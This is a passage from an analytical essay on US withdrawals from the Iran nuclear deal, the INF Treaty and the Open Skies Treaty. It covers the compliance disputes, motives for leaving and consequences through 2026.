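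A provision known as snapback prevented Russia and China from vetoing the return of sanctions on Iran. Under the resolution, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The old sanctions would then return automatically unless the Council adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the sanctions relief. A single Western power could veto that resolution and so restore the sanctions over everyone else's objections.

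In exchange, the deal recorded Iran's position that it would treat any return of the sanctions as grounds to stop performing its commitments "in whole or in part". Each side could therefore punish the other by abandoning the deal, but neither had a milder penalty that was comparably effective.

### The American exit

Donald Trump campaigned against the deal in 2016 and told a pro-Israel lobby group that dismantling it was his "Number-One priority". He kept it in place for more than a year after taking office. Phillips reports in *State Department Confirms Iran Compliant With Nuclear Deal* that Secretary of State Rex Tillerson told Congress in April 2017 that Iran was complying. According to Jaffer, advisers and European allies repeatedly persuaded Trump to wait while they looked for ways to strengthen the agreement.

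In October 2017 Trump refused to make the periodic certification that the review act required, saying that the sanctions relief was not "appropriate and proportionate" to what Iran had given up. He did not base the refusal on a breach of the limits. In January 2018 he announced that the United States would leave the deal unless its flaws were fixed by 12 May. American diplomats discussed changes with Britain, France and Germany, without Iran. The Algemeiner's *US Diplomat Leading Negotiations With Europe on Future of Iran Deal* quotes the chief American negotiator calling the deal a commitment "by an administration that's no longer in office". During the talks Trump replaced Tillerson and the national security adviser, who had both favoured staying, with Pompeo and John Bolton, who wanted to leave.

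Trump announced the withdrawal on 8 May, four days before the deadline. ICJ's *Annexes to the Application Instituting Proceedings* (2018), which Iran filed at the International Court of Justice, reprints his speech and memorandum. He objected that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not address ballistic missiles or Iran's support for armed groups across the Middle East. He also said that inspectors lacked an unqualified right to enter military sites.

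Critics thought the deal could fail even if Iran obeyed it, because it only postponed the danger and benefited Iran financially in the meantime. After eight years Iran could begin making two advanced types of centrifuge, up to 200 of each a year, though at first without their rotors. The cap on operating machines would end after ten years, and the caps on the stockpile and enrichment level after fifteen. Iran could then lawfully run a large enrichment industry with a breakout time of weeks. By then it would have had years of oil income, and Western companies with contracts in Iran would lobby against new sanctions.

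Jaffer records further complaints from critics, who said that sanctions had forced Iran to negotiate and that the deal gave up this leverage just as it was working. They also objected that the deal accepted enrichment on Iranian soil, which American policy had long opposed, and let Iran avoid fully accounting for its past work on weapons. A week before the United States left the deal, Israel published documents from a secret Iranian archive about that work. Most of the work dated from before 2004, and the IAEA had reported on it in 2015, but the archive strengthened the argument that Iran had lied about its aims.

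Supporters answered that some commitments would never expire, including Iran's duties under the NPT and a ban on listed work towards designing a nuclear explosive. They also saw little sense in giving up limits in 2018 on the grounds that those limits would end in 2026 or 2031. The case for leaving depended largely on whether renewed sanctions could produce a better agreement before Iran expanded its programme. Trump predicted that Iran's leaders would eventually want a new and lasting deal.

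Few of the facts the critics cited were new in 2018. Obama had accepted a deal that had end dates and did not cover missiles, and Iran had supported armed groups for decades. In his memorandum, Trump alleged only one breach of the deal's numerical limits, that Iran had twice exceeded its limit in 2016 on heavy water, which is used in some reactors that produce plutonium. Iran was less than one tonne over the 130-tonne limit each time, and it shipped the surplus abroad. The day after the US left the deal, the IAEA's head, Yukiya Amano, confirmed that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Britain, France and Germany shared many of Trump's concerns but stayed in. Trump himself described the decision in the memorandum as "making good on my pledge". The change of president therefore explains the timing better than a new threat or an Iranian violation does.

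### Iran's response, 2018–2022

Trump ordered officials to restore all the sanctions within 180 days, and they finished in November 2018. The European governments, Russia and China stayed in the deal but could not replace what Iran had lost. European banks and oil companies that traded with Iran risked losing access to the American financial system, and most withdrew. Iran's crude oil exports fell from about 2.5 million barrels a day in early 2018 to well under one million in 2019.

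Iran still kept to the limits for a year. On 8 May 2019 it announced that it would begin abandoning them in stages, arguing that the deal entitled it to do so in response to the sanctions. In July it exceeded the 300-kilogram stockpile limit and then the 3.67 per cent enrichment limit. In November it resumed enrichment at Fordow. After the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in January 2020, Iran stopped observing any limit on its centrifuges.

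The United States could leave the deal in a day, but by leaving it also lost any recognised claim to the deal's enforcement machinery. In August 2020 the Trump administration tried to trigger snapback, arguing that the resolution still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members, including Britain and France, rejected this because the United States had announced the end of its own participation.

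Iran took larger steps in 2021. It began enriching uranium to 20 per cent in January, and in February it stopped applying the deal's additional inspection measures, though inspections continued under its older, binding agreement with the IAEA. In April, after an explosion at Natanz that it blamed on Israel, it began enriching to 60 per cent, which no country without nuclear weapons had done before. Iran had no convincing civilian need for uranium enriched to that level. By early 2023 American officials estimated the breakout time at about 12 days.

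President Joe Biden took office in January 2021 offering to return to the deal if Iran did. Talks began in Vienna that April and nearly succeeded in 2022. Iran demanded a guarantee that the United States would not leave again, but Biden couldn't bind his successor, and he lacked the votes for a treaty, as Obama had in 2015. The talks also stalled over the American listing of Iran's Revolutionary Guards as a terrorist organisation, and over an IAEA investigation into uranium traces at undeclared sites. It is unclear whether any guarantee would have secured a deal. But Cotton's warning had come true, which gave Iran a concrete reason to value an American promise less than it had in 2015.

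### Strikes, sanctions and war, 2025–2026

Trump returned to office in 2025 and opened new talks with Iran. By mid-June Iran held about 9,900 kilograms of enriched uranium in all forms, almost 50 times the deal's limit. About 440 kilograms of this was enriched to 60 per cent. By the IAEA's measure, about 42 kilograms at that level is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had material for around ten. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, the inspection duties that come with the NPT.

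Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and military leaders the next day, and on 22 June American aircraft bombed Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. The Congressional Research Service notes that the United States then called for a return to talks. Iran instead passed a law in July that suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors unable to account for the uranium.

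Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August, seven weeks before the power was due to expire. On 19 September only four Council members voted to continue the sanctions relief, five short of the nine needed, and the old UN sanctions returned on 28 September. The mechanism worked as its designers intended, since Russia and China could not stop it. But both countries joined Iran in calling the move invalid, which weakens the sanctions. On 18 October Iran declared that the resolution and all its restrictions had ended.

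On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities. Xinhua's *Iran's atomic chief says nuclear talks not authorized by supreme leader* (2026) summarises what followed. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, and tightened its hold on the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route for much of the world's oil. The two sides reached a ceasefire on 8 April. On 18 June Iran and the United States signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement on the nuclear programme and sanctions. They missed the 17 August deadline.

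By early December the parties had no nuclear agreement and no date for one. Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, said on 7 December that Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei had not authorised nuclear talks, that no IAEA inspectors were in Iran, and that Iran was not considering access to the bombed sites. The foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, sounded more open. In Xinhua's *Tehran never leaves negotiating table, ready to engage in talks* (2026), he says that diplomacy remains possible, but that Iran does not trust the United States and wants it either to meet seven demands or to take confidence-building steps. In RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, the security chief says that Iran will not send its enriched uranium abroad under any deal. Iran had met the 300-kilogram limit in 2015 by shipping uranium out.

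Iran also remained in the NPT, though some of its politicians wanted to leave. Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026) reported a withdrawal bill on 20 September. Nine days later the deputy speaker said parliament would consider it, according to Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026). Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026) reported that a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a popular demand in November.

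These statements are weak evidence that Iran will leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, because parliament does not control nuclear policy. In *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026), the Egyptian news site Veto quotes Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of parliament's security committee, as saying that higher officials had instructed that Iran would not withdraw. He thought Iran should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon, since even debating withdrawal before then could bring further harm. North Korea left first and announced two years later that it had nuclear weapons.

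### Did the legal form matter?

Jaffer blames the deal's end largely on how Obama made it. Obama saved the agreement in 2015 by avoiding the Senate, but this left it without a bipartisan group of senators who had voted for it and might defend it later. The deal's lack of legal force also let Trump leave immediately and let his diplomats dismiss it as another administration's policy.

But Trump left the Iran deal only slightly faster than Bush left the ABM Treaty, which the Senate had approved by 88–2. Trump withdrew less than 16 months after taking office, and Bush was out within 17 months of his own inauguration, including the six months' notice. Trump also left the INF Treaty in 2019, though the Senate had approved it by 93–5. These withdrawals show that a large Senate vote will not stop a later president who wants to leave. Legal form may still matter, since both treaties lasted more than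 30 years, far longer than the Iran deal.

The United States and Iran also had a binding treaty, the 1955 Treaty of Amity, which protected trade between them, sent disputes to the International Court of Justice, and required a year's notice to leave. Iran used it to challenge the reimposed sanctions. On 3 October 2018 the court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to trade in medicine, food and aircraft safety equipment. Pompeo announced the same day that the United States would end the treaty. Because the treaty was binding, Iran got a hearing, a limited order in its favour and another year of formal protection, but it did not regain the sanctions relief.

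The deal's non-binding form and the domestic opposition to it are hard to separate as causes of its collapse. Presidents choose political commitments when they lack the votes for a treaty, so non-binding agreements tend to have more domestic opponents and would probably fail more often even if their legal status made no difference. Republican opposition ruled out a treaty in 2015, and the same party then won the presidency with a candidate who had promised to end the deal. A treaty with 67 Senate votes might well have lasted longer, partly because winning those votes would have required longer limits or rules on missiles, terms that Iran might have refused.

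Obama's realistic alternative to a non-binding deal was probably no deal. His deal held Iran to strict limits for more than three years, including the year after the American exit. Changing US law might have protected the deal better than signing it. If Congress had repealed the sanctions, as the EU did with its own, Trump could not have restored them just by letting waivers lapse. He could still have imposed new ones under emergency powers, but he would have had to build and defend them himself. But Congress, which opposed the deal, would have had to approve the repeal.

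## The INF Treaty: a disputed missile and a rival outside the treaty, 2014–2019

President Trump announced on 20 October 2018 that the United States would leave the INF Treaty, five months after he left the Iran deal. Iran had kept to its limits, whereas by the end of 2018 all of NATO agreed that Russia was breaking the INF Treaty's central ban. But Trump also complained about China, which had never joined the treaty and could build as many of the banned missiles as it liked. Russia could have met the first complaint by destroying the disputed missile, but it could do nothing about China's missiles.

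### A ban that outlived its inspections

Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the treaty in December 1987. It banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional. The ban covered ballistic missiles, which a rocket launches on a high arc, and cruise missiles, which fly under power like small aircraft. Missiles of the same range on ships and aircraft stayed legal.

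The ban grew out of European fears about the SS-20, a Soviet missile with three warheads and a range of about 4,000 kilometres. It could hit most of NATO's European members but not the United States. Some allies doubted that an American president would retaliate for an attack on Bonn if the Soviets might then strike New York. In 1979 NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering to negotiate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the Soviet Union eventually destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States destroyed 846.

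Inspectors visited listed bases at short notice and kept a permanent post outside one missile factory in each country. The ban had no end date, but the treaty provided for inspections only until May 2001. After that, each side had to rely on satellites and other intelligence. Either party could take a complaint to the treaty's Special Verification Commission, but the commission could not rule on who was right. When the United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, American inspectors had no right to examine it.

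### The American case against the 9M729

The accusation concerned a cruise missile that Russia calls the 9M729. The fullest official account is a November 2018 statement, *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*. Coats said that Russia had probably begun developing the missile in secret by the mid-2000s and had finished a full series of flight tests by 2015.

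The treaty let a country launch from the ground, as a test, a missile meant for ships or aircraft, as long as it used a fixed launcher built only for testing. Russia fired the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, then from a mobile launcher to distances below 500 kilometres. Seen alone, the long flights could pass for tests of a naval missile, and the short ones for tests of a legal short-range weapon.

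Neither reading holds if both launchers fired the same missile. The treaty defined a cruise missile's range as the farthest it could fly before running out of fuel, and it treated all missiles of one type alike. Suppose a missile flies 2,000 kilometres from the fixed launcher and 450 kilometres from a truck. The first flight shows that it can fly at least 2,000 kilometres, and the second shows that a truck can launch it. Under the treaty, it is therefore a ground-launched missile with a range of at least 2,000 kilometres, even if it has never flown that far from a truck.

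American intelligence needed years to establish that the tests involved the same missile. The United States knew about the tests in 2008, but Rose Gottemoeller, a senior State Department official, later told Congress that the early tests could have been of a legal naval or air-launched missile. The Obama administration briefed members of Congress in late 2011, raised the matter with Russia in May 2013 and published a noncompliance finding in July 2014. Two Republican senators asked whether the administration had kept quiet in 2010 to protect New START, which the Senate was then debating. The ambiguity of the early tests explains at least part of the delay.

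Obama wrote to Putin about the finding, and American and Russian officials met in September 2014. The Special Verification Commission discussed the dispute in November 2016 and December 2017 but did not resolve it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States gave Russia the coordinates of the tests, the names of the companies that made the missile and Russia's own designation for the launch vehicle. Russia began to deploy the missile in December 2016, according to press reports.

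### Russia's denials and counter-charges

Russia at first said it could not tell which missile the Americans meant. It acknowledged the 9M729 only after the United States made the name public in late 2017. Then it described the missile as an upgrade for its short-range Iskander system, and said a flight to maximum range in September 2017 had covered less than 480 kilometres. Coats said Russia still refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher, which were the basis of the American case.

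In Geneva on 15 January 2019, Russian diplomats reportedly offered to display the missile and demonstrate that it could not reach the banned range. In return, they wanted the United States to show that its missile-defence launchers in Romania could not fire cruise missiles. The Americans refused. Eight days later, Russia showed the missile's canister to journalists and foreign military attachés, and said the missile was slightly longer than its predecessor because it had a larger warhead and guidance system. American and NATO officials stayed away. The display proved very little, because observers cannot determine a missile's range from the outside of its canister.

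Russia's interest in Romania came from the most serious of its three counter-charges. Since 2016 the United States had operated a missile-defence site there, and it was building another in Poland. Both used the Mk-41, a launcher that fires Tomahawk cruise missiles from American warships. Russia argued that putting the Mk-41 on land created a banned cruise missile launcher. The United States replied that the land version had never fired a cruise missile and lacked the equipment to do so. The treaty's wording favoured the Americans, since a launcher fell under the ban if a party had tested it with a banned missile or built it for one.

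A later test made the Russian worry look more reasonable. On 18 August 2019, sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States fired a Tomahawk from a ground-based Mk-41 in California. The Pentagon said the launcher differed from the one in Romania, which may well be true, but the test showed that a Mk-41 on land could launch cruise missiles. A visit to the Romanian site would have been an easy way to answer the charge while the treaty was still in force.

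Russia's second charge was that some of the rockets the United States used as targets in missile-defence tests had the range of banned missiles. One of them, the Hera, flew about 1,000 kilometres. But the treaty covered only missiles that a party had designed or tested to deliver weapons, and the Hera carried none. Russia's third charge was that long-range armed drones met the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States answered that drones return and can be reused. Pentagon lawyers had cleared all three programmes, though they were not neutral, since they worked for the department that ran them. Even if correct, none of the charges would have excused Russia's secret missile programme, which began in the mid-2000s.

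### What outsiders could confirm

The United States never published its flight data, so independent analysts could not check the central claim and at first had to guess which missile it concerned. Many suspected the R-500, another cruise missile for the Iskander system, until American officials said it was a different weapon. Others suggested a naval missile that Russia had tested from the wrong kind of launcher. By 2019 nobody disputed that the 9M729 existed or that Russia had deployed it, and the argument was only about its range.

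The missile's range was hard to settle because one flight rarely reveals a cruise missile's maximum range. According to the Congressional Research Service, a cruise missile can turn, change height and land with fuel left. This also weakens Russia's defence, because a missile that flew less than 480 kilometres in 2017 could still have a much longer range.

Allied governments had intelligence that analysts lacked. In July 2018 NATO's leaders said only that a violation was the most plausible explanation, since Russia had given no credible answer about the missile. In November the Dutch government told its parliament that it had confirmed the violation with its own information. On 4 December NATO's foreign ministers declared that Russia had developed and fielded a missile that broke the treaty.

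Russia very probably did violate the treaty. Stronger evidence of this came in October 2025, when Ukrainian officials told Reuters that Russia had fired the 9M729 at Ukraine 23 times since August, and that one of the missiles had flown more than 1,200 kilometres. Ukraine has an interest in making this claim, and Russia could have modified the missile after 2019. Still, the report fits the American account and is hard to reconcile with Russia's stated limit of 480 kilometres.

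### China's missiles

When Trump announced the withdrawal, he said it was "unacceptable" for the United States to keep to the agreement while Russia and China built such missiles. Three days later, John Bolton, his national security adviser, told reporters in Moscow that the treaty belonged to the Cold War and did not suit "a multi-polar ballistic missile world".

The complaint had substance, because China had more than 2,000 ballistic and cruise missiles, about 95 per cent of which would have violated the treaty if China were a party, according to April 2017 testimony to Congress by Admiral Harry Harris, who commanded American forces in the Pacific. These missiles could hit American ships and bases in East Asia, according to an August 2019 analysis from Rice University's Baker Institute. The United States could aim missiles at China from ships and aircraft, but the treaty barred it from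 putting them on land.

Supporters of withdrawal saw military advantages in land-based missiles. A truck-mounted launcher costs far less than a destroyer and can be hidden, whereas China knows the location of every large airfield. But General Paul Selva, the second most senior American officer, told senators in 2017 that the armed forces could meet all their requirements within the treaty. He said they needed to strike targets at the ranges the treaty covered, but did not need to do it from the ground. In addition, no Asian ally had agreed in 2019 to host land-based missiles.

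Trump said he wanted a new agreement that included China. China predictably refused. By Harris's figures, it would have had to scrap nearly its whole missile force, while the United States kept its sea- and air-launched missiles.

Russia had the same problem with its neighbours. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, recalls in his memoir that his Russian counterpart, Sergei Ivanov, told him in 2007 that Russia wanted to leave the treaty and deploy missiles "to counter Iran, Pakistan, and China". That year Russia proposed at the United Nations to open the treaty to every country with such missiles. The United States supported the idea, but no other country joined. By then Russia was probably already working on the 9M729. Coats thought Russia cheated rather than leave because this kept the United States bound by the treaty. The missiles of third countries may therefore have given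 both Russia and the United States a reason to abandon the limits, though Russia did so in secret.

### Why Trump left when Obama had stayed

Obama knew about the violation and about China's missiles but kept the United States in the treaty. His officials argued that it still served American and allied security, and they tried to bring Russia back into compliance. Staying also made military sense, because Russia had to keep its force small enough to hide while it denied the violation, but could build such missiles openly and in any number if the treaty ended. However, Obama imposed no sanctions over the missile, and five years of complaints brought Russia almost no penalty.

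Comparing the two presidents is not quite fair, because Trump inherited a worse violation. The missile was still in testing for nearly all of Obama's time in office, but it was in service when Trump took over. Even so, Trump's administration began by continuing Obama's policy. In December 2017 it announced sanctions on companies involved in making the 9M729. It also announced research on an American equivalent, which the treaty allowed as long as nobody tested or produced one. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. A senior American diplomat, Thomas Shannon, told a Russian newspaper that the administration valued the treaty as "a pillar of international security and stability". Congress authorised $58 million for countermeasures. The Washington Times (2017) quotes a Pentagon official, Robert Soofer, as saying the purpose was to "deny Russia any significant military advantage" from its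 violation.

Ten months later Trump announced that he was withdrawing from the treaty. No public evidence suggests that the missile had become much more dangerous in between, but Bolton had become national security adviser in April 2018. In 2011, three years before the noncompliance finding, he had co-written a newspaper article calling for either bringing more countries into the INF Treaty or abandoning it. The Diplomat's *Revealed* (2018) points to Bolton as a simpler explanation for the withdrawal than the violation. This slightly overstates his role, because others in the administration were also losing patience. Defence Secretary Jim Mattis, who had spoken in 2017 of bringing Russia back into compliance, called the situation "untenable" in early October 2018.

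The order of events also suggests that Trump had made up his mind before he tried a final remedy. He announced the exit in October. In December, Secretary of State Pompeo gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, a delay that European allies had asked for. The Americans said they would accept only the verifiable destruction of the missiles, their launchers and supporting equipment. Russia could have done this, and the treaty's ban on possessing such missiles already required it. But Russia had little reason to think that complying would save the treaty, because the complaint about China would remain.

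Russia did not try hard either. After more than five years of denial, it waited until less than three weeks before the deadline to offer a display of the missile. Andrea Thompson, the American official in charge of the talks, said that inspecting the missile would not confirm how far it could fly. A thorough inspection might still have given the Americans some evidence, since a cruise missile's range depends heavily on its fuel and weight. Neither government seems to have pressed for one.

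NATO's members accepted the accusation and, in February 2019, supported the withdrawal. By contrast, the main European allies rejected Trump's decision to leave the Iran deal. The allies' support for leaving the INF Treaty is weaker evidence about his motives, because NATO declared the violation six weeks after he had announced the exit. The allies were not parties to the treaty, so they never had to decide whether to leave it themselves. The Baker Institute describes the European Union's reaction as ambiguous at best, and criticises Trump for leaving before any ally had agreed to host the new missiles.

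US actions after the treaty ended fit the China motive better than the Russian one. The day after it ended, the new defence secretary, Mark Esper, said he wanted to place missiles in Asia, preferably within months. In December 2019, four months after the Tomahawk test, the United States tested a ballistic missile of the banned type. The US Army sent its first launcher abroad in April 2024, almost five years after Esper's statement, to the Philippines.

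The violation made the exit legally and politically easy, and without it NATO would almost certainly have objected. But Obama had stayed in the treaty for years despite the violation, and Trump had done the same for his first 21 months. The timing of the exit has more to do with China and the people around Trump in 2018.

### The missiles return

Putin suspended Russia's participation on 2 February 2019, the day after the American announcement. He soon offered to replace the treaty with a promise not to deploy the formerly banned missiles in any region until the United States deployed its own there. Liang (2025), in *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*, writes that the United States and its allies rejected the offer almost at once because Russia had already deployed the 9M729. American officials had counted four battalions of the missile by 2019.

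In October 2020 Putin also offered inspections. Western inspectors could check that there were no 9M729s in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania, and Russians could visit the American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland. The Trump administration had refused a similar exchange in Geneva. The Biden administration was more interested, and said in January 2022 that it was willing to discuss limits and transparency measures. It broke off the talks when Russia invaded Ukraine the following month.

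Typhon, the American launcher that went to the Philippines, fires Tomahawks and uses a variant of the Mk-41 that Russia had complained about. In July 2024 the United States announced that it would station Typhon and a faster missile, Dark Eagle, in Germany from 2026. Meduza's *Russia ends unilateral moratorium on deploying intermediate- and shorter-range missiles* (2025) reports that Putin responded by threatening to drop his moratorium. The Army took both weapons to Australia in July 2025, and Typhon to Japan that September.

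Russia dropped its moratorium on deploying short- and intermediate-range missiles on 4 August 2025. The foreign ministry said that the conditions for keeping it "have disappeared", as translated in the Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short intermediate range missiles*. It cited the planned American deployment in Germany and the American missiles in Asia. The American deployments were real, but Russia had already fielded the 9M729 before the treaty ended, and in November 2024 it had fired a new intermediate-range ballistic missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro.

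The Pentagon said in 2024 that Russia had based the Oreshnik on the RS-26, a missile that fell outside the INF Treaty because of a loophole. The treaty judged a new ballistic missile by the longest distance it had flown in tests, so a single flight beyond 5,500 kilometres made it an intercontinental missile, which the treaty did not cover. Russia flew the RS-26 about 5,800 kilometres in 2012, and then twice flew it only 2,050 kilometres. Senators had worried about this loophole in 1988, and Reagan's chief negotiator confirmed that the treaty allowed such testing. The State Department later tried to narrow the loophole for missiles tested with different payloads, but it is unclear whether Moscow ever agreed. Russia could therefore do much of the development of an intermediate-range ballistic missile without clearly breaking the treaty.

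Putin said in August 2025 that Russia had begun serial production of the Oreshnik. In December 2025, Russia announced that the missile had entered service in Belarus, which borders three NATO members. Russia fired another Oreshnik at western Ukraine in January 2026.

American plans for Europe have been less steady. Höller's *German defense minister laments long-range strike 'gap' caused by planned US drawdown* (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration had effectively shelved the German deployment while withdrawing thousands of troops. Two months later, according to Defense News' *Germany to buy US Tomahawks in shift toward own long-range capability* (2026), Chancellor Friedrich Merz agreed with the American government at a NATO summit that Germany would buy Tomahawks and Typhon launchers instead, in numbers that remain secret. Großwald's *Pistorius and Hegseth Sign a Statement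 of Intent on US Arms Production* (2026) describes internal documents that give 2031 for the first missile's arrival, two years later than planned. Six European countries, including Germany, are also working together on their own long-range missiles.

Sputnik's *US Placing Missiles in Europe to Cancel Strategic Stability Talks Prerequisites* (7 September 2026) reports that, according to Russia's foreign ministry, putting American missile systems in Norway would destroy the basis for talks with Washington on strategic weapons.

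Meduza's *Europe ready to discuss conflict-prevention mechanisms with Russia* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported on 10 November that European governments were ready to talk with Russia about measures that could include restrictions on missile deployments. Restoring the 1987 ban would be harder now than in 2019, when only two governments had to agree. Germany will soon own missiles of the banned type, other European countries plan to build them, and China still has no reason to give up its own.

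## The Open Skies Treaty, 2020–2021

In May 2020, less than ten months after the INF Treaty ended, the United States gave notice that it would leave the Open Skies Treaty, again accusing Russia of violations. The treaty let 34 countries photograph one another's territory from unarmed aircraft. Unlike the INF Treaty, it did not limit any weapons, so leaving it would not free the United States to build new ones.

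### How the flights worked

In 1955, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union allow observation flights over each other's territory, but Moscow rejected the idea as spying. George H. W. Bush revived it in 1989 to test whether the Soviet Union was really opening up. Twenty-four countries signed the treaty in 1992, and it entered into force in 2002.

Each member had to accept a yearly quota of flights, based loosely on its size, and could not make more flights than it accepted. The Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021) gives the quotas as 42 for the United States, 42 for Russia and Belarus together, and two for Portugal. One country could use at most half of another's quota, so the United States could fly over Russia and Belarus up to 21 times a year.

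To photograph a Russian tank base under the treaty, for example, Canada had to give Russia at least 72 hours' notice before its aircraft arrived and present a flight plan at least 24 hours before the observation flight. The base commander might therefore learn the route only a day ahead. Russia had four hours to review the plan and could ask for changes only for safety or logistical reasons. Russian monitors flew on the aircraft. Russia received a copy of the images, and any other member could buy them.

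The *Treaty On Open Skies* (Government of Canada, 2002) capped the cameras' resolution at 30 centimetres, so two objects closer together than that would blur into one. This is sharp enough to identify artillery, fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that companies sell slightly sharper satellite images, at 25 centimetres. But most members had little or no access to satellites of their own, as Davis explains in *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*. The flights let them take their own pictures, which Russia could hardly call forgeries when its own monitors had been on board.

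Members made more than 1,500 flights between 2002 and 2019. *The U.S. Withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Sokov, 2021) cites a count of 181 American flights over Russia and Belarus and 77 Russian flights over the United States.

### Three alleged violations

By 2020 the State Department had accused Russia of three violations. *ELN Live Brief on the US withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty* (Shah, 2020) quotes the charges. The best known concerned Kaliningrad, where Russia keeps a large military force. In 2014 Russia limited each flight over the region to a total of 500 kilometres. It said it did so because a Polish flight that April had criss-crossed the region and disrupted civilian air traffic.

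Judging by the rules in *The End of the Open Skies Treaty and the Politics of Compliance* (Graef, 2020), Russia's 500-kilometre limit on flights over Kaliningrad was a breach. A member could set a separate limit for a detached territory only if the territory lay more than 600 kilometres from the mainland, or if its distance from the starting airfield exceeded 35 per cent of the maximum flight distance. Kaliningrad met neither condition. It is too close to the mainland, and it is only about 1,000 kilometres from the airfield at Kubinka, near Moscow. Flights from Kubinka could cover 5,500 kilometres, so the territory would have had to be more than 1,925 kilometres away. Russia argued that a 500-kilometre flight could still photograph 77 to 98 per cent of the region. That may be true, but the treaty made no exception for limits that did little harm.

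Russia had also closed a corridor 10 kilometres wide along its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two breakaway regions of Georgia. Russia had recognised both as independent states after its 2008 war with Georgia, and the treaty barred flights within 10 kilometres of a non-member's border. The other members regarded the regions as part of Georgia, a treaty member, so they considered the closure a breach. It had little practical effect, because American cameras could photograph the corridor from outside it. Georgia had refused Russian flights over its territory since 2012, which Sokov says could also count as a violation. Because of the dispute, Georgia blocked the yearly distribution of flight quotas, which stopped all regular flights in 2018.

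The third charge was that on 20 September 2019 Russia refused to let a joint American and Canadian mission fly over Tsentr, a large military exercise. Russia cited air safety. Graef finds that the treaty allowed safety to restrict flights only in bad weather, so the refusal was probably a breach as well. Russia said it had offered another time, which the United States turned down.

Russia eased some of these restrictions before the American exit. In February 2020 it let the United States, Estonia and Lithuania fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. In March an American ambassador reported that Russia had promised to be less reluctant to allow flights over major exercises, according to *United States Gives Notice of Withdrawal from Treaty on Open Skies* (2020). Russia had also offered in 2018 to open the border corridor if Georgia admitted Russian flights, but the two countries never reached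 an agreement.

By 2017 the United States had imposed restrictions of its own, limiting Russian flights over Hawaii and stopping Russian crews from staying overnight at two air bases. Russia called these steps violations, but the United States said it had complied fully.

From 2005 to 2017 the State Department's public reports raised concerns about Russia's compliance but did not formally find it in violation. The 2018 report, the first that the Trump administration prepared itself, did. Even then, Graef points out, the United States did not allege a "material breach", as it had done over the INF Treaty.

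### The targeting claim

In May 2020, Secretary of State Pompeo also said Russia appeared to be using Open Skies images to help target critical infrastructure in the United States and Europe with precision-guided conventional weapons. Christopher Ford, a senior State Department official, declined to give details and conceded that this was "not a violation per se". The treaty did not restrict how members used the images.

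Military officials disagreed about how much Russia gained from the flights. In 2016 the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, Vincent Stewart, told Congress that they gave Russia "incredible foundational intelligence" on bases, ports and infrastructure. Vice Admiral Terry Benedict told Congress the same year that the images were "of only incremental value" compared with Russia's other sources (quoted in Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*). Graef calls the targeting claim far-fetched because the limit on image resolution had not changed since 2002. The public evidence for the accusation is thin, though classified evidence might support it.

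### Old aircraft and new satellites

The United States flew its missions in two ageing OC-135B aircraft that still used film cameras. The aircraft broke down so often that in 2017 the United States completed only 64 per cent of its scheduled flights over Russia. Defence Secretary Mattis told a senator in May 2018 that the treaty remained in America's best interests and that the aircraft needed replacing. Congress had restricted funding for American flights and equipment since 2014, but the Air Force eventually budgeted for two new aircraft. It cancelled them in July 2020, after the United States had decided to leave the treaty.

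Opponents of the treaty thought new aircraft would be a waste. Marshall Billingslea, Trump's arms control envoy, said that anyone could download commercial satellite images "in a matter of seconds". Critics of this argument asked how, in that case, Russia could be learning so much from its Open Skies flights. Both arguments could be partly right, because an aircraft can fly beneath clouds and does not have to follow a fixed orbit. But American flights over Russia had the same advantages. A former senior official told Reif and Bugos that the flights had photographed railway lines that were hard to capture in a single satellite pass, which helped the United States understand how Russia might transport nuclear warheads.

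The allies stood to lose more than the United States did. The Pentagon offered to explore giving them additional images, but Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned that it takes time to prepare secret images for release. He also expected other governments to dismiss commercial images as doctored or biased.

### The American exit

Trump signalled in October 2019 that he meant to leave the treaty, and SWP (2020), a German research institute, reports that NATO was officially informed in November. In Arms Control Today's *Trump Officials Threaten Open Skies Treaty*, an unnamed senior official explained the decision by saying, "We get nothing out of it." In January 2020 the conservative Heritage Foundation's *Stay in the Open Skies Treaty…For Now* argued against leaving yet.

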